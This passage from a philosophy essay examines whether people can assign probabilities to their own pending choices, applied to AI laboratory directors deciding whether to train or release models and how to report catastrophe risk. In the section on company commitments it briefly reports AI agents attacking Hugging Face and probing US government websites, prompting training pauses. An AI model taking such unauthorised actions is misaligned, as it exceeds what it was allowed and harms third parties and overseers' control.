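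This gives them a reply to Hájek's point about superior evidence. They accept that a person has a way of knowing her own choice that no onlooker has, but add that using it prevents her from using the onlooker's way while she is deciding. Hájek's response is that people can have a credence without attending to it. Being absorbed in the case for waiting doesn't make a director lose her opinion about how such meetings usually end.

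Liu and Price don't much mind this response. They say that anyone may call the director's stored opinion a credence, provided they make clear that it has stopped playing its normal role. They think much of the dispute is about the words "credence", "agent" and "deliberation". Joyce, for example, counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so he says that people who are still deciding have beliefs about what they will do. For Ramsey, a belief had to respond to evidence, so a belief about one's own act can only come after the intention. Liu and Price read Levi the same way. On their reading, all three agree that people don't decide what to do by weighing evidence about what they are likely to do.

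They are probably right about Joyce and Levi, but the wording matters a lot when a director states a number in public. If she says there is a 75% chance that her laboratory will proceed, she may be reporting its record or describing how strongly she currently leans towards proceeding. Only the record is the kind of evidence a forecaster would use.

### Resolutions that are hard to keep

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks that Hájek's examples, such as choosing between red and white wine, are too easy. Someone who decides on the red can just order it. Vavova instead considers a woman deciding whether to run a marathon, which takes months of training, when she has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will keep this one goes against her evidence, but if she believes that she will probably give up, it's hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to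 run.

Vavova compares the woman who tends to give up with one who always sticks to her training but can run only if she wins a place in a lottery, which she has a 30% chance of doing. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first woman would be wrong to see her own chances as the bookmaker does, because she would be treating something that is up to her as if it weren't, and might even cause herself to fail.

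Vavova thinks the runner should still take her record into account. A smoker who forgets how hard it is to quit may try to do it alone at a stressful time, and fail for that reason. People can learn from their records how difficult a task is and what help they need. Vavova therefore holds that deliberation complicates prediction without ruling it out. She hasn't settled what this means in numbers, but she sketches two possibilities. Perhaps the runner's credence that she will give up should be lower than the 70% her record suggests, or perhaps she should keep that figure but hold it less firmly. The first suggestion breaks a widely accepted rule that credences should match known objective chances.

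Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, go further. Their runner has an 80% chance of getting a place in a race and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running. If she decides to run and also adopts the bookmaker's 80% for whether she will follow through, she has to say that she will run but that there is a 20% chance she won't, which they consider incoherent. They think her belief that she will run should rest on her reasons for running, such as the admiration of people she cares about. It needs no evidence about what she is likely to do, because her reasoning is supposed to settle whether she runs. An election forecaster, by contrast, is trying to predict a result that doesn't depend on the forecaster's reasoning.

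They do allow some conditions. The runner can decide "I'll run unless I injure my ankle", since an injury would give her a reason to stop. She can't decide "I'll run unless I feel like staying in bed", because merely wanting to skip the race gives her no reason to skip it. A laboratory director who decides to wait could likewise add "unless new tests show that the model is safe", but not "unless we lose patience".

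Marušić and Schwenkler admit that the runner may not *know* that she will run. They compare her to someone who has done a long calculation correctly but doesn't know the answer, because she has evidence that she often makes slips. So the runner firmly believes something that she concedes she doesn't know. That may be harmless, or even helpful, when nobody else depends on her. It is a much bigger problem if a regulator is relying on a laboratory's resolution to wait, because the regulator needs to allow for the 20%. Marušić and Schwenkler say that no bookmaker will think as the runner does.

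### Being certain and still having to decide

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft dated 20 April, distinguishes prediction from decision by the question a person is answering. She rejects the idea that the two belong to separate "standpoints" that a person has to switch between. A player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to lose it on purpose. Either way she expects to lose. When she predicts, she is answering *whether she will lose*, which anyone could ask about any player and answer from evidence. When she decides, she is answering *whether to lose*, which only she can settle, by considering the reasons for losing.

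Answering one of these questions never amounts to answering the other. Hieronymi imagines a volunteer who lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain that can control her thoughts. They promise not to make her do anything out of character, and tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, so she predicts she will go. But her prediction won't make her walk. For her to walk intentionally, the neuroscientists have to make her decide to walk, and she will decide by thinking about what is good about a walk, not about the evidence that she will take one.

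Many philosophers infer that a person who is deciding must ignore such predictions, or at least cannot regard her choice as certain. Hieronymi disagrees, citing what she calls the happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should do. Someone may be certain that she will accept a job or marry her partner, for the same reasons that her best friend is certain of it. She still has to accept the job, and it would be unreasonable for her to leave the decision unmade just because she knows what she will decide.

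An opponent could say that such a person is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case where the prediction comes from someone else. A woman is thinking about adopting a child, and her trusted therapist is confident that she will. "Yes, I know I will," she says. But she hasn't decided, because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her therapist expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them, she need not suspend her confidence in the prediction. If anything, it grows, because her therapist turns out to know her well.

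This is a good counterexample to the claim that nobody can predict and deliberate at once. It is also a problem for Liu and Price, since the woman seems to know what she will do from an onlooker's evidence while she is still deliberating. They could answer that she sets the therapist's word aside whenever she weighs the reasons, but that would not show that she has lost the credence. Someone who does a sum without relying on the answer at the back of the book can still believe that answer is right.

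Levi would object that a woman who is certain she will adopt has no choice left to make. Levi's weak thesis requires her to think that, for all she knows, her decision could go either way. Hieronymi answers that someone deciding need only think the future is open in the sense that what happens depends on her decision. Hieronymi therefore sides with Hájek in denying that certainty removes an option.

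The same distinction separates certainty from what Hieronymi calls imperviousness. An outcome is impervious to a person's efforts if nothing she decides will affect it. She gives the example of a genetic condition that has a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The patient is uncertain about the outcome, but it makes no sense for her to try to change it, and she should plan around it. Hieronymi calls this the fatalistic attitude. Certainty and imperviousness can occur together or apart:

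| | Nothing she decides will affect it | It depends on what she decides |
|---|---|---|
| **She is certain of it** | That she will die some day | That she will take the job |
| **She is uncertain of it** | Whether the genetic condition becomes terminal | Whether she will keep up her marathon training |

### Fatalism about AI

A high probability of an AI catastrophe does not mean that nobody can prevent it, though people sometimes treat it that way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe is 90% likely if a laboratory proceeds and 5% likely if it waits, and that everyone is 99% sure it will proceed. The overall probability is 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 89%. The laboratory's directors can still bring it down to 5% by waiting. The figure is high mainly because everyone expects them to proceed. Conversely, the directors might be unable to reduce a risk of only 2%, if it came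 from a model that someone else had already released and nobody could recall.

An outcome can also be impervious to one person but not to another. An engineer at this laboratory who has no say in the decision may reasonably plan around the 89%, but the directors may not. The belief that Coxon attributed to Anthropic's staff, that rivals will be less responsible, is partly a belief that the outcome is impervious because others will carry on if one company stops. That may be true of a single company but false of several governments acting together. Supporting it requires an estimate of what would happen if the company stopped, which a high p(doom) doesn't provide.

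A director who says "we're going to build it, so there's no point in discussing whether we should" treats her decision like the genetic condition. Hieronymi, following Jean-Paul Sartre, counts this as bad faith, because the director pretends that a prediction has settled what she still has to decide. The opposite mistake is to infer that a risk must be small because it is up to us. Vavova's smoker is an example of how something can be up to a person and still be very hard for her to do.

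A subtler kind of fatalism treats a prediction about what one will do as a reason to do it now. Joyce thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should". Hieronymi is more permissive, and allows that the volunteer with the chip might sensibly decide to walk straight away because she is going to walk anyway and would rather not wait. But Hieronymi also discusses Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Stephen White. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets, so he reasons that he will betray his friend's secret sooner or later and may as well do it now, when it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre is treating his own weakness as an opportunity. White and Hieronymi would accept Pierre telling the secret now if his reason were that he would otherwise blurt it out later and do more harm.

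A laboratory that reasoned "We'll give in and train it eventually, so let's start now and earn the revenue" would be making Pierre's bad argument. It would be making his better one if it reasoned "We'll give in eventually, so let's train it now, while we can still contain it", but only if the prediction is true and the directors can't find a way to stop themselves giving in.

### What a laboratory head could say

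Suppose a journalist asks the head of a laboratory, just before she decides, how likely she is to approve a training run. She has approved nine of the last twelve. On Hájek's view, she can answer "75%" and mean by it what the journalist would mean, or adjust the figure for any inclination she has noticed in herself.

Ramsey, and Price in his earlier work, would have her reply that she hasn't decided yet and that her choice isn't something for her to estimate. She could still say how dangerous she thinks each option is. Liu and Price would add that she may quote her forecasting team's figure, or the one she gave last week, as long as she doesn't present it as her answer to the question she is now deciding. Joyce would let her say "60%" despite the record, if that is where her deliberation has brought her so far, but the journalist should then take the number as a description of her current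 intentions.

Suppose she is inclined to wait but worries that her board will talk her out of it. Vavova would want her to take the nine approvals as a warning that holding back is hard, and to arrange support beforehand. Once she has resolved to wait, Marušić and Schwenkler would let her say "we will wait", without a percentage, as long as waiting is up to her. They wouldn't let her claim to know it. Now suppose a deputy who has worked with her for years is sure she will wait, and she trusts his judgement. Hieronymi would let her tell the journalist both that she is certain to wait and that she hasn't decided yet, an answer most of the others would find odd.

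## Predicting a later choice versus making the present one

Most defenders of the crowding-out thesis apply it only to the choice a person is making now, so nearly everyone in this dispute would have let the laboratory head answer with a percentage if the journalist had asked a month earlier. Rabinowicz quotes a 1991 paper in which Levi says that someone facing two choices in sequence "might very well assign" probabilities, at the first, to what he will do at the second. The later options are not yet available to him, so he isn't applying any rule of choice to them, and predicting what he will do doesn't make the rule redundant. He can treat his own later choices as he treats other people's. For example, a director who decides in March whether to train a model can forecast her September decision about releasing it.

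Spohn's principle that a decision model must not contain probabilities for acts doesn't settle which acts it covers. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, distinguishes two readings. The principle could concern acts that a person can perform now and that extend into the future, or acts that she can't perform now but will be able to perform later. Ledwig argues for the first reading, because the second would force people to reinterpret much of what they say about themselves. Spohn took "I'm unlikely to wear shorts next winter" to express doubt about whether the occasion will arise. Ledwig had earlier pointed out that this interpretation can't work for "I'm unlikely to run 100 metres in nine seconds next year", because the speaker doubts that she could run that fast even if she had the occasion, such as an Olympic final.

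However, the permission to predict has a limit. Suppose the director can release the model only if she trains it, and thinks there is a 40% chance she will release it once she has trained it. Levi has no objection to this conditional probability. But if she adds that the overall chance of a release is 20%, she implies a 50% chance that she will now choose to train it. As Rabinowicz notes, the strong thesis therefore extends to any later act whose probability depends on the present choice.

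Levi also concluded that a problem with several steps is not equivalent to a single choice among complete plans, such as "train the model and then hold it back", although decision theorists often treat it as one. In March the director can choose to train the model, but she can't yet choose to hold it back and can only intend to and estimate whether she will.

### A credence that disappears overnight

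Suppose the director thinks on Monday that there is a 60% chance she will approve the release at Tuesday's meeting. She bases this on her record and what she knows about the company's finances. When she sits down to decide on Tuesday morning, she has no new information and remembers exactly how she arrived at 60%. Yet if the crowding-out thesis is right, she should no longer have any credence about whether she will approve the release.

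Hájek objects that this breaks two widely accepted rules. One is conditionalization, which says that when a person learns some evidence, her new credence in a proposition should equal her old credence in it given that evidence. If the director would have put the chance of approval at 35% given an objection from her lawyers, she should move to 35% when the objection arrives. But under this rule, no evidence could justify moving from 60% to having no credence. Nor could she use the rule to regain a credence after the meeting, because it requires an old one.

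The other rule, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, requires a person's present credence to equal the average of the credences she expects to have at a later time. If the director thinks she is equally likely to be at 80% or at 40% by Tuesday, she should be at 60% on Monday. If she expects to have no credence on Tuesday, there is nothing to average, and her 60% violates the rule.

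Hájek adds a case in which someone reads a detailed file about an unnamed person facing a decision and forms an opinion about what that person will do. Then she discovers that the file is about her. He thinks it would be odd if her opinion vanished at that moment, since all she has learned is whose decision it is.

Rabinowicz rejects the thesis but suggests a way to defend it. Perhaps the mind has one module that estimates probabilities and another that makes choices. The choice module needs some of the first module's estimates, such as how dangerous a release would be, but not its estimate of what the director will choose. Monday's 60% could then remain in the first module while the second works without it. But this suggestion weakens the thesis considerably, since the director would still have her credence and would only be unable to use it in making the decision.

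Liu and Price answer that gaps of this kind are commonplace. In their example, a detective called Marple was 75% confident that the butler was the murderer, but at lunch she found new evidence and is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she "is 75% confident" would mislead his superiors, because she has stopped relying on that figure and hasn't yet replaced it. Anyone who takes time to think will have such intervals, so no real person satisfies a rule that forbids them. Marple would also break the Reflection Principle if she knew before lunch that she would spend the afternoon thinking.

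This is a good answer to the complaint about gaps, but it doesn't explain why the director's gap should open at all. Marple gave up her 75% because she had found something, whereas the director has found nothing. Liu and Price acknowledge this difference and rely on their argument from transparency to explain it: while the director is making up her mind, she answers "will I?" by asking "should I?". So the comparison with Marple isn't enough by itself, and someone who rejects the argument from transparency can still raise Hájek's objection. The answer matters less to people outside the room, who can go on using Monday's 60% on Tuesday whether or not the director can.

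### Professor Procrastinate

Even people who agree that a later choice is predictable disagree about what to do with the prediction. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces it to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, but many philosophers know it from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, which Chung (2019) retells in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. A journal invites the professor, who is the best person for the job, to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, which is the worst outcome because the book would go unreviewed. If he declines, someone less suitable will review it.

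*Actualists* think he should decline, because they judge an act by what would actually happen if he performed it, including his later failure. *Possibilists* think he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him and only his own conduct prevents him from completing it.

Possibilism is alarming when the stakes are high, because a person could be obliged to take the first step of an excellent plan even though she knows she won't complete it and that starting it will lead to disaster. Possibilists reply that her obligation to complete the plan is unconditional, and that she may also have a conditional obligation to do the next best thing *given* that she won't complete it. A friend should probably tell the professor to decline, but the possibilist Fred Feldman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, denies that this makes the advice true. Similarly,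 if lives depend on a child turning right, and he always does the opposite of what he is told, one should tell him to turn left even though he should turn right.

Critics complain that actualism lets people off too easily, since a man can escape a duty by being the sort who would neglect it. Jackson and Pargetter's version also gives the professor two duties he can't both perform. He ought to decline, because he wouldn't write the review, and he ought to accept and write, because that would be best. Their reply, quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that if he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would not have had a duty to decline. This shows that he can avoid wrongdoing, but he still has two incompatible duties on the day the invitation arrives.

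Goldman avoided the conflict by narrowing what counts as an option. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a course of action "securable" if the person can form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. "Accept and write" isn't securable for the professor, because he will put off the writing whatever he intends today. This brings Goldman close to Levi, who also denied that a whole plan is a present option, though his concern was prediction rather than duty.

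### Training a model that one might release

The professor's story stipulates what he would do. In practice people have only a probability, and it can decide the matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that if a laboratory doesn't train a certain model, the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If the laboratory trains it and then holds it back, using it only to find and repair weaknesses in other systems, the risk falls to 2%. If it trains the model and releases it, the risk is 12%. Let r be the probability that the laboratory, having trained the model, will release it after all. The risk of training is then

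2% × (1 − r) + 12% × r = 2% + 10% × r

| Probability of releasing it after all (r) | Risk if the laboratory trains | Compared with not training (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 points lower |
| 0.1 | 3% | 2 points lower |
| 0.3 | 5% | the same |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2 points higher |
| 1 | 12% | 7 points higher |

Training is therefore the safer choice only if r is below 0.3. A possibilist would train whatever r is, because training and then holding the model back is the best plan available. Someone who treats her likely later conduct as a fact would first estimate r, and each 0.1 reduction in r would lower the risk of training by one percentage point. Once the model exists, r no longer matters, because she is choosing between a 2% risk and a 12% risk. On risk alone, she should hold the model back. She needs an estimate of r in March because other considerations, such as revenue or a rival's launch,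 may prevail in September.

Theorists of choice over time distinguish two policies she might follow. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later and picks the best first step given that prediction, so with r at 0.5 she doesn't train. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and later sticks to it because she adopted it, even if another option has come to look better. Edward McClennen and David Gauthier are the main defenders of resolute choice. A director who really is resolute trains the model, holds it back and ends up with the 2%, which the sophisticated director never gets. But a director who merely calls herself resolute still faces whatever r her character and circumstances give her.

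Hieronymi thinks confidence in one's own resolve can be a good reason to start on a difficult course. When that confidence is missing, she thinks people should look for a way to change the prediction, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The professor could make a side bet that he will finish the review. If he has no such device, she thinks he should decline, because simply resolving harder would be irresponsible when his failure would hurt other people. By the same reasoning, a director's good intentions don't justify training the model if she can't bring r below 0.3.

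### How well people predict their own conduct

This would matter less if people were good judges of their own r. Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, asked students at Cornell University about five weeks before a charity flower sale whether they would buy a daffodil. 83% said they would, but 43% did. The students also estimated that 56% of their fellow students would buy one, which was much more accurate. So people don't necessarily forecast their own choices better than onlookers do, even if Hájek is right that they have more evidence about themselves. The students would have predicted more accurately if they had followed Levi and regarded their own later choices as they regarded other people's.

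People also misjudge how long their own work will take. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as it could, they predicted only 49.

An error as large as the students' error about the daffodils would lead the laboratory to the wrong decision. A director who put her chance of giving in at 17% would calculate a 3.7% risk from training, and train. If the true chance was 57%, the risk was 7.7%, and she should not have trained the model. The laboratory's error might be smaller, because buying a flower is trivial and easily forgotten, while a board has minutes, lawyers and staff who may hold it to its word. But it might also be larger, because the laboratory could gain billions of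 dollars by giving in, and the students saved only the price of a flower.

### What the companies' commitments reveal about r

In their safety frameworks, AI companies say what they will later do if a model proves dangerous. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In the February 2026 version, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would take the lead. OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, adding that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, OpenAI says it will "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework.

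These revisions show that a company can end up releasing a model without breaking a promise. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a laboratory will weaken its commitment before it applies, and a 10% chance that it will break the commitment if it doesn't weaken it. Then r is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.33, and training the model in the example is the more dangerous choice. Someone who considered only whether the laboratory would break its commitment would have put r at 0.10.

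A clause about competitors can be honest, since a rival's release may be a good reason to change course, as an injured ankle was for Marušić and Schwenkler's runner. But r still has to include that possibility, because the public faces the risk of a release whether or not the company had a good reason for it.

The companies' conduct in 2026 is better evidence than the wording of their policies. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after its agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. That month, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The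 Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also adopted a rule requiring staff to pause a training run or evaluation immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm. Like Ulysses' rope, the rule leaves them less room to talk themselves into carrying on.

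OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was a conditional decision, but OpenAI controlled whether the condition was met, because the condition was its own confidence. OpenAI also expected that it would have to "hit pause" again, which is the kind of prediction about one's own later choices that Levi allowed.

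Two pauses in three months count against the view that a leading company will never stop, but they are much weaker evidence about r. Each followed an incident that had embarrassed the company, and both concerned training. Keeping a finished model off the market is harder, because the company has already paid for it and loses revenue while it waits. The choice is also less stark than in the example. The Next Web notes that both companies release some models to selected partners first, which presumably carries a risk between 2% and 12%. A release after a pause, with better safeguards, may also be less dangerous than one without a pause, in which case the 12% is too high.

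None of this gives a precise value for r. But the policies have loosened as competition has grown, and both pauses applied to training rather than release, so a promise to hold a model back is not enough to justify putting r below 0.3. To convince outsiders that r is that low, a company would have to give someone else the power to stop the release.

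## From one's own options to the outcomes that depend on them

If Levi is right and a director has no credence about whether she will proceed, she can't have an unconditional credence about anything that depends on that choice either. Such a credence would imply one about proceeding, just as an overall risk of 10% implied a 75% chance of proceeding. Spohn concluded in 1977 that a model that gives someone an unconditional probability for an event assumes that she thinks her choice makes no difference to it.

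### How the gap spreads

Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. He believes that his wife will worry if, and only if, he goes to Iraq. If he were 30% confident that she will worry, he would have to be 30% confident that he will go to Iraq. So if he isn't allowed a credence about where he will go, he isn't allowed one about whether she will worry, even though he isn't deliberating about her state of mind.

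Any correlation is enough, even one weaker than this. Suppose she has an 80% chance of worrying if he goes to Iraq and a 10% chance if he goes to Italy. If he puts the overall chance of her worrying at 31%, his credence in going to Iraq has to be (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%.

In the laboratory director's case, the catastrophe takes the place of the wife's worry, and its risk is 12% if the director proceeds and 4% if she waits. But she would also have to give up her credences about next year's revenue, whether a rival will launch first, and whether her pension will be worth anything, because all of these depend on her decision.

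This also applies to some of her later choices. In another of Hájek's examples, he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food one Tuesday night, and expects to make the same choice next Tuesday for the same reasons. Levi lets people predict their later choices, but Hájek can't predict next Tuesday's without also predicting tonight's. Similarly, a director who applies the same test to every model couldn't say how likely she is to approve next year's model while she is still deciding about this year's.

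Even a partial opinion about an outcome can limit the probability that someone gives to their own options. If Hájek is 90% confident that he will go somewhere on holiday, he can be at most 90% confident that he will go to Italy. Similarly, if the director thinks there is an 80% chance that at least one laboratory will train a model of this size, she can give at most an 80% chance that hers will. Levi would not allow her even this upper limit. In his formulation, the set of probability distributions that she may use for her options should be empty, and "at most 80%" leaves many distributions in the set.

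Liu and Price don't think any of this is a problem, and they answer Hájek with "welcome to the real world". In their example, a detective named Marple believes that if the butler is the murderer, he will probably kill again. While she is working out what her new evidence about the butler means, she has no settled credence about a second murder either.

Marple may still have to make some decisions before she has finished thinking, such as whether to post a guard at the house. Hájek shows how a missing credence can get in the way. Suppose someone has no credence in a proposition G, not even zero, and can choose either nothing or a ticket that pays a million dollars if G is true. She should obviously take the ticket, but she can't calculate its expected utility.

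The director is in a better position than Marple, because the probability she lacks is that of her own decision. Suppose an emergency shutdown system is worth buying only if the risk of catastrophe is above 8%. She can decide about the system and training together, and will find that the system is worth buying if she proceeds with training (12% risk) but not if she waits (4%). If she has to order the system months before she decides about training, Levi lets her predict that later decision. Either way, she can decide well without an overall probability. Its absence inconveniences journalists, insurers and governments who want a single number from her.

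### What she can still say

Even the 12% and the 4% may seem undefined if the director has no P(a), because textbooks define the conditional probability P(D | a) as the probability that D and a are both true, divided by P(a).

Hájek rejects the crowding-out thesis, but he had already given its defenders a way to answer this difficulty. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003), he argues that conditional probability does not mean a ratio of unconditional probabilities. If you believe a coin is fair, the probability that it lands heads, given that Hájek tosses it fairly, is obviously ½. Yet you may have no opinion about whether he will toss it, since he may hate tossing coins or may not have made up his mind. He adds that the example works equally well if you are the one deciding whether to toss the coin.

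*What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* concludes that conditional probabilities should be taken as basic. On this view, the director can start from 12% and 4% without calculating them from other probabilities. One objection is that a ratio can be known when its parts aren't. If two children balance on a seesaw, their weights are in the ratio of 1 to 1, whatever they weigh. Hájek replies that the children do at least have weights, whereas you may have no credence about the toss.

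Her figures still have to be consistent with one another. Rabinowicz suggests that a set of probabilities with gaps is acceptable if someone could in principle fill the gaps without contradiction. The 12% and 4% pass this test, since they are compatible with any chance of proceeding. If the director added that the overall risk was 15%, her figures would fail, because the chance of proceeding would have to be (0.15 − 0.04) ÷ 0.08, or about 138%. The same check works on published figures when someone gives an overall risk as well as a risk for each course of action.

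Spohn thought a decision model needs only conditional probabilities like these. He favoured a model by Peter Fishburn that has a separate set of probabilities for the consequences of each act and none for the acts themselves. He called such models "the most natural and satisfactory", though he admitted it seemed hopeless to derive all those probabilities from people's preferences alone.

What remains for the outcome itself is the range across options, 4% to 12%, which the director can state without giving anything away.

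### Answers that give the choice away

The director still has to be careful about other questions. Rabinowicz, crediting Levi, warns that conditional probabilities can imply the missing credence in the director's own act if they are given in both directions, from act to outcome and from outcome to act.

Suppose a journalist asks her to imagine that the catastrophe has happened, and to say how likely it is that her laboratory had gone ahead. She says 90%. Then he asks her to imagine ten years without a catastrophe, and she says 73.3%. These sound like harmless remarks about hindsight. But together with her 12% and 4%, they give two equations:

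P(a) = 0.9 × P(D) + 0.733 × (1 − P(D))

P(D) = 0.12 × P(a) + 0.04 × (1 − P(a))

The first equation simplifies to P(a) = 0.733 + 0.167 × P(D), and the second to P(D) = 0.04 + 0.08 × P(a). Substituting the second into the first gives P(a) = 0.740 + 0.013 × P(a), so P(a) is 0.75 and P(D) is 0.10. What she told the journalist therefore implies a 75% chance that she will proceed, although she never forecast her decision.

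He could have stopped after her first answer. A catastrophe is three times as likely if she proceeds as it is if she waits, so learning that one had happened would triple the odds that she had proceeded. If the odds would then be 9 to 1, they must be 3 to 1 now, which is a 75% chance. Even a vague remark such as "if it happens, it will more likely than not have been us" implies that she has more than a 25% chance of proceeding.

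She can refuse to answer such questions without losing anything she needs to compare her options.

### How much depends on her influence

How much the missing credence matters depends on how far the decision-maker can move the risk. The derivation that follows is new, not a result from the literature, but it uses only the total-probability identity. With two options, that identity can be rewritten as

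P(D) = P(D | b) + [P(D | a) − P(D | b)] × P(a)

The expression in square brackets is how much her choice changes the risk, which is also the width of the range across her options. Since P(a) lies between 0 and 1, leaving it unspecified makes P(D) uncertain by exactly that width.

Suppose her choice moves the risk only from 9% to 10%. Then "about 10%" is accurate whatever she does, and she can say it without predicting her choice, even if the crowding-out thesis is true. But if the risk is 4% if she waits and 12% if she proceeds, no single number is accurate for both choices. Saying 4% would imply that she will wait, 12% that she will proceed, and 8% that she is equally likely to do either.

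Suppose listeners take "about 10%" to cover anything from 7.5% to 12.5%. This is what they could then infer about her choice:

| Risk with the safer option | Risk with the riskier option | Difference | What "about 10%" implies about her chance of taking the riskier option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 10% | 0.1 points | nothing |
| 9% | 10% | 1 point | nothing |
| 7% | 11% | 4 points | at least 13% |
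| 4% | 12% | 8 points | at least 44% |
| 1% | 30% | 29 points | between 22% and 40% |

An exact probability for an outcome implies a probability for her own choice, however small her influence on the outcome. If the riskier option would raise the risk from 9% to 10% and she says "9.6%", she implies a 60% chance that she will take it. So, strictly speaking, the crowding-out thesis rules out an exact probability for any outcome she can affect at all. This hardly matters for p(doom), since nobody claims to know it to a tenth of a percentage point.

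It also means the thesis is a weak objection to Hubinger's "above 10%", because his own choices probably change the risk by much less than a percentage point. The thesis is a stronger objection to an estimate by the head of a leading laboratory or a president, but only while that person is making a decision that would change the risk substantially.

A choice can be important even if the range is narrow. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk corresponds to about 80 million expected deaths. The width in points can also be misleading when risks are small. A choice that raises the risk from 0.1% to 1% adds less than a point but makes the catastrophe ten times as likely, and "about half a percent" would describe neither option well.

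Influence can also extend beyond what a choice causes. Hájek imagines having a twin who faces the same decision and will choose as he does. His choice doesn't cause the twin's, but if he had a credence about the twin's choice, he would also have one about his own. Suppose an engineer thinks that hundreds of colleagues are weighing the same reasons for resigning and will probably do as she does. To estimate the risk if she resigns, she has to use the risk given that many of them leave. The range of risk across her options could therefore be much wider than her own work would suggest.

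### Ways to report the risk

If the director wants to tell the public how dangerous the situation is while she is still deciding, she could say "between 4% and 12%". Some theorists would treat this as an imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of one. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* uses such sets to show that a conditional probability can be sharp when the unconditional ones are vague. Every function in the director's set would give a 12% risk if she proceeds and 4% if she waits, but the probability that she proceeds would vary from one function to another.

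In the standard betting picture, someone with this opinion would pay at most 4 for a ticket that pays 100 if the catastrophe happens, and would sell one for no less than 12. At prices between 4 and 12, she would neither buy nor sell. Levi often used sets of probabilities like this, but he didn't apply them to a person's own options. For him, "4% to 12%" would just be two separate conditional probabilities.

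If someone publishes only the two ends of the range, readers can't tell which end belongs to which option. A scientist might also say "between 4% and 12%" because she doesn't know how dangerous the technology is and thinks the laboratory's decision makes no difference. Her uncertainty is a reason to do more research, whereas the director could lower the probability to 4% by waiting.

Confusing the two can reverse a decision. The proceed-or-wait example uses invented values of −100 for a catastrophe, +10 for success now and +6 for success later. A board member who assumes that the whole range of risk applies to both options will value proceeding at between −3.2 and 5.6, and waiting at between −6.72 and 1.76. Proceeding then looks better at every level of risk, although waiting is better when each option is given its correct risk.

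People outside the laboratory have a different difficulty with a range, because they need a further rule to act on it. Suppose a foreign government can pay 5 for a defence programme that has an 80% chance of stopping the catastrophe if one is on its way. At a risk of 10%, the programme is clearly worth buying, since the expected loss is 7 with it and 10 without it. With only the range to go on, the answer depends on the rule:

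| | Expected loss at 4% | Expected loss at 12% | Worst thing that can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy the programme** | 5.8 | 7.4 | a loss of 105 |
| **Don't buy it** | 4 | 12 | a loss of 100 |

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed choosing the option with the best expected value under the least favourable probability, which favours buying the programme (7.4 against 12). Under Levi's rule, as Rabinowicz describes it, one first keeps every option that is best on some probability in the set, then chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Both options pass the first step, because not buying is best at 4% and buying is best at 12%. The second step favours not buying, because the programme might fail, and the government would then have lost its money on top of suffering the catastrophe. The two rules therefore lead to opposite choices about a programme that anyone who held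 the 10% probability would buy.

The director could instead publish a table giving the risk as 12% if we proceed and 4% if we wait. The table would show how her choice affects the risk, and readers could add their own forecast of what she will do. A government that thinks she is 90% likely to proceed would calculate an overall risk of 11.2%. This is an advantage because people can be better at forecasting other people's behavior than their own, as the Cornell students were with the daffodils.

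But a table gets long once the options are realistic. "Wait" might mean waiting six months, until a rival catches up, or until outside auditors approve, and each could carry a different risk. It's also hard to hold anyone to the figures, since the laboratory will take only one option and nobody will observe what would have happened under the others. A reader who has no idea what the director will do still can't work out an overall risk from the table.

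A single number such as 10% is easy to quote, and outsiders can use it directly in their own plans, but it combines a judgement about the technology with one about what the director will do. If she says 10% in March and 8% in April, a reader can't tell whether she had encouraging test results or only became less inclined to proceed, with her chance of doing so falling from 75% to 50%.

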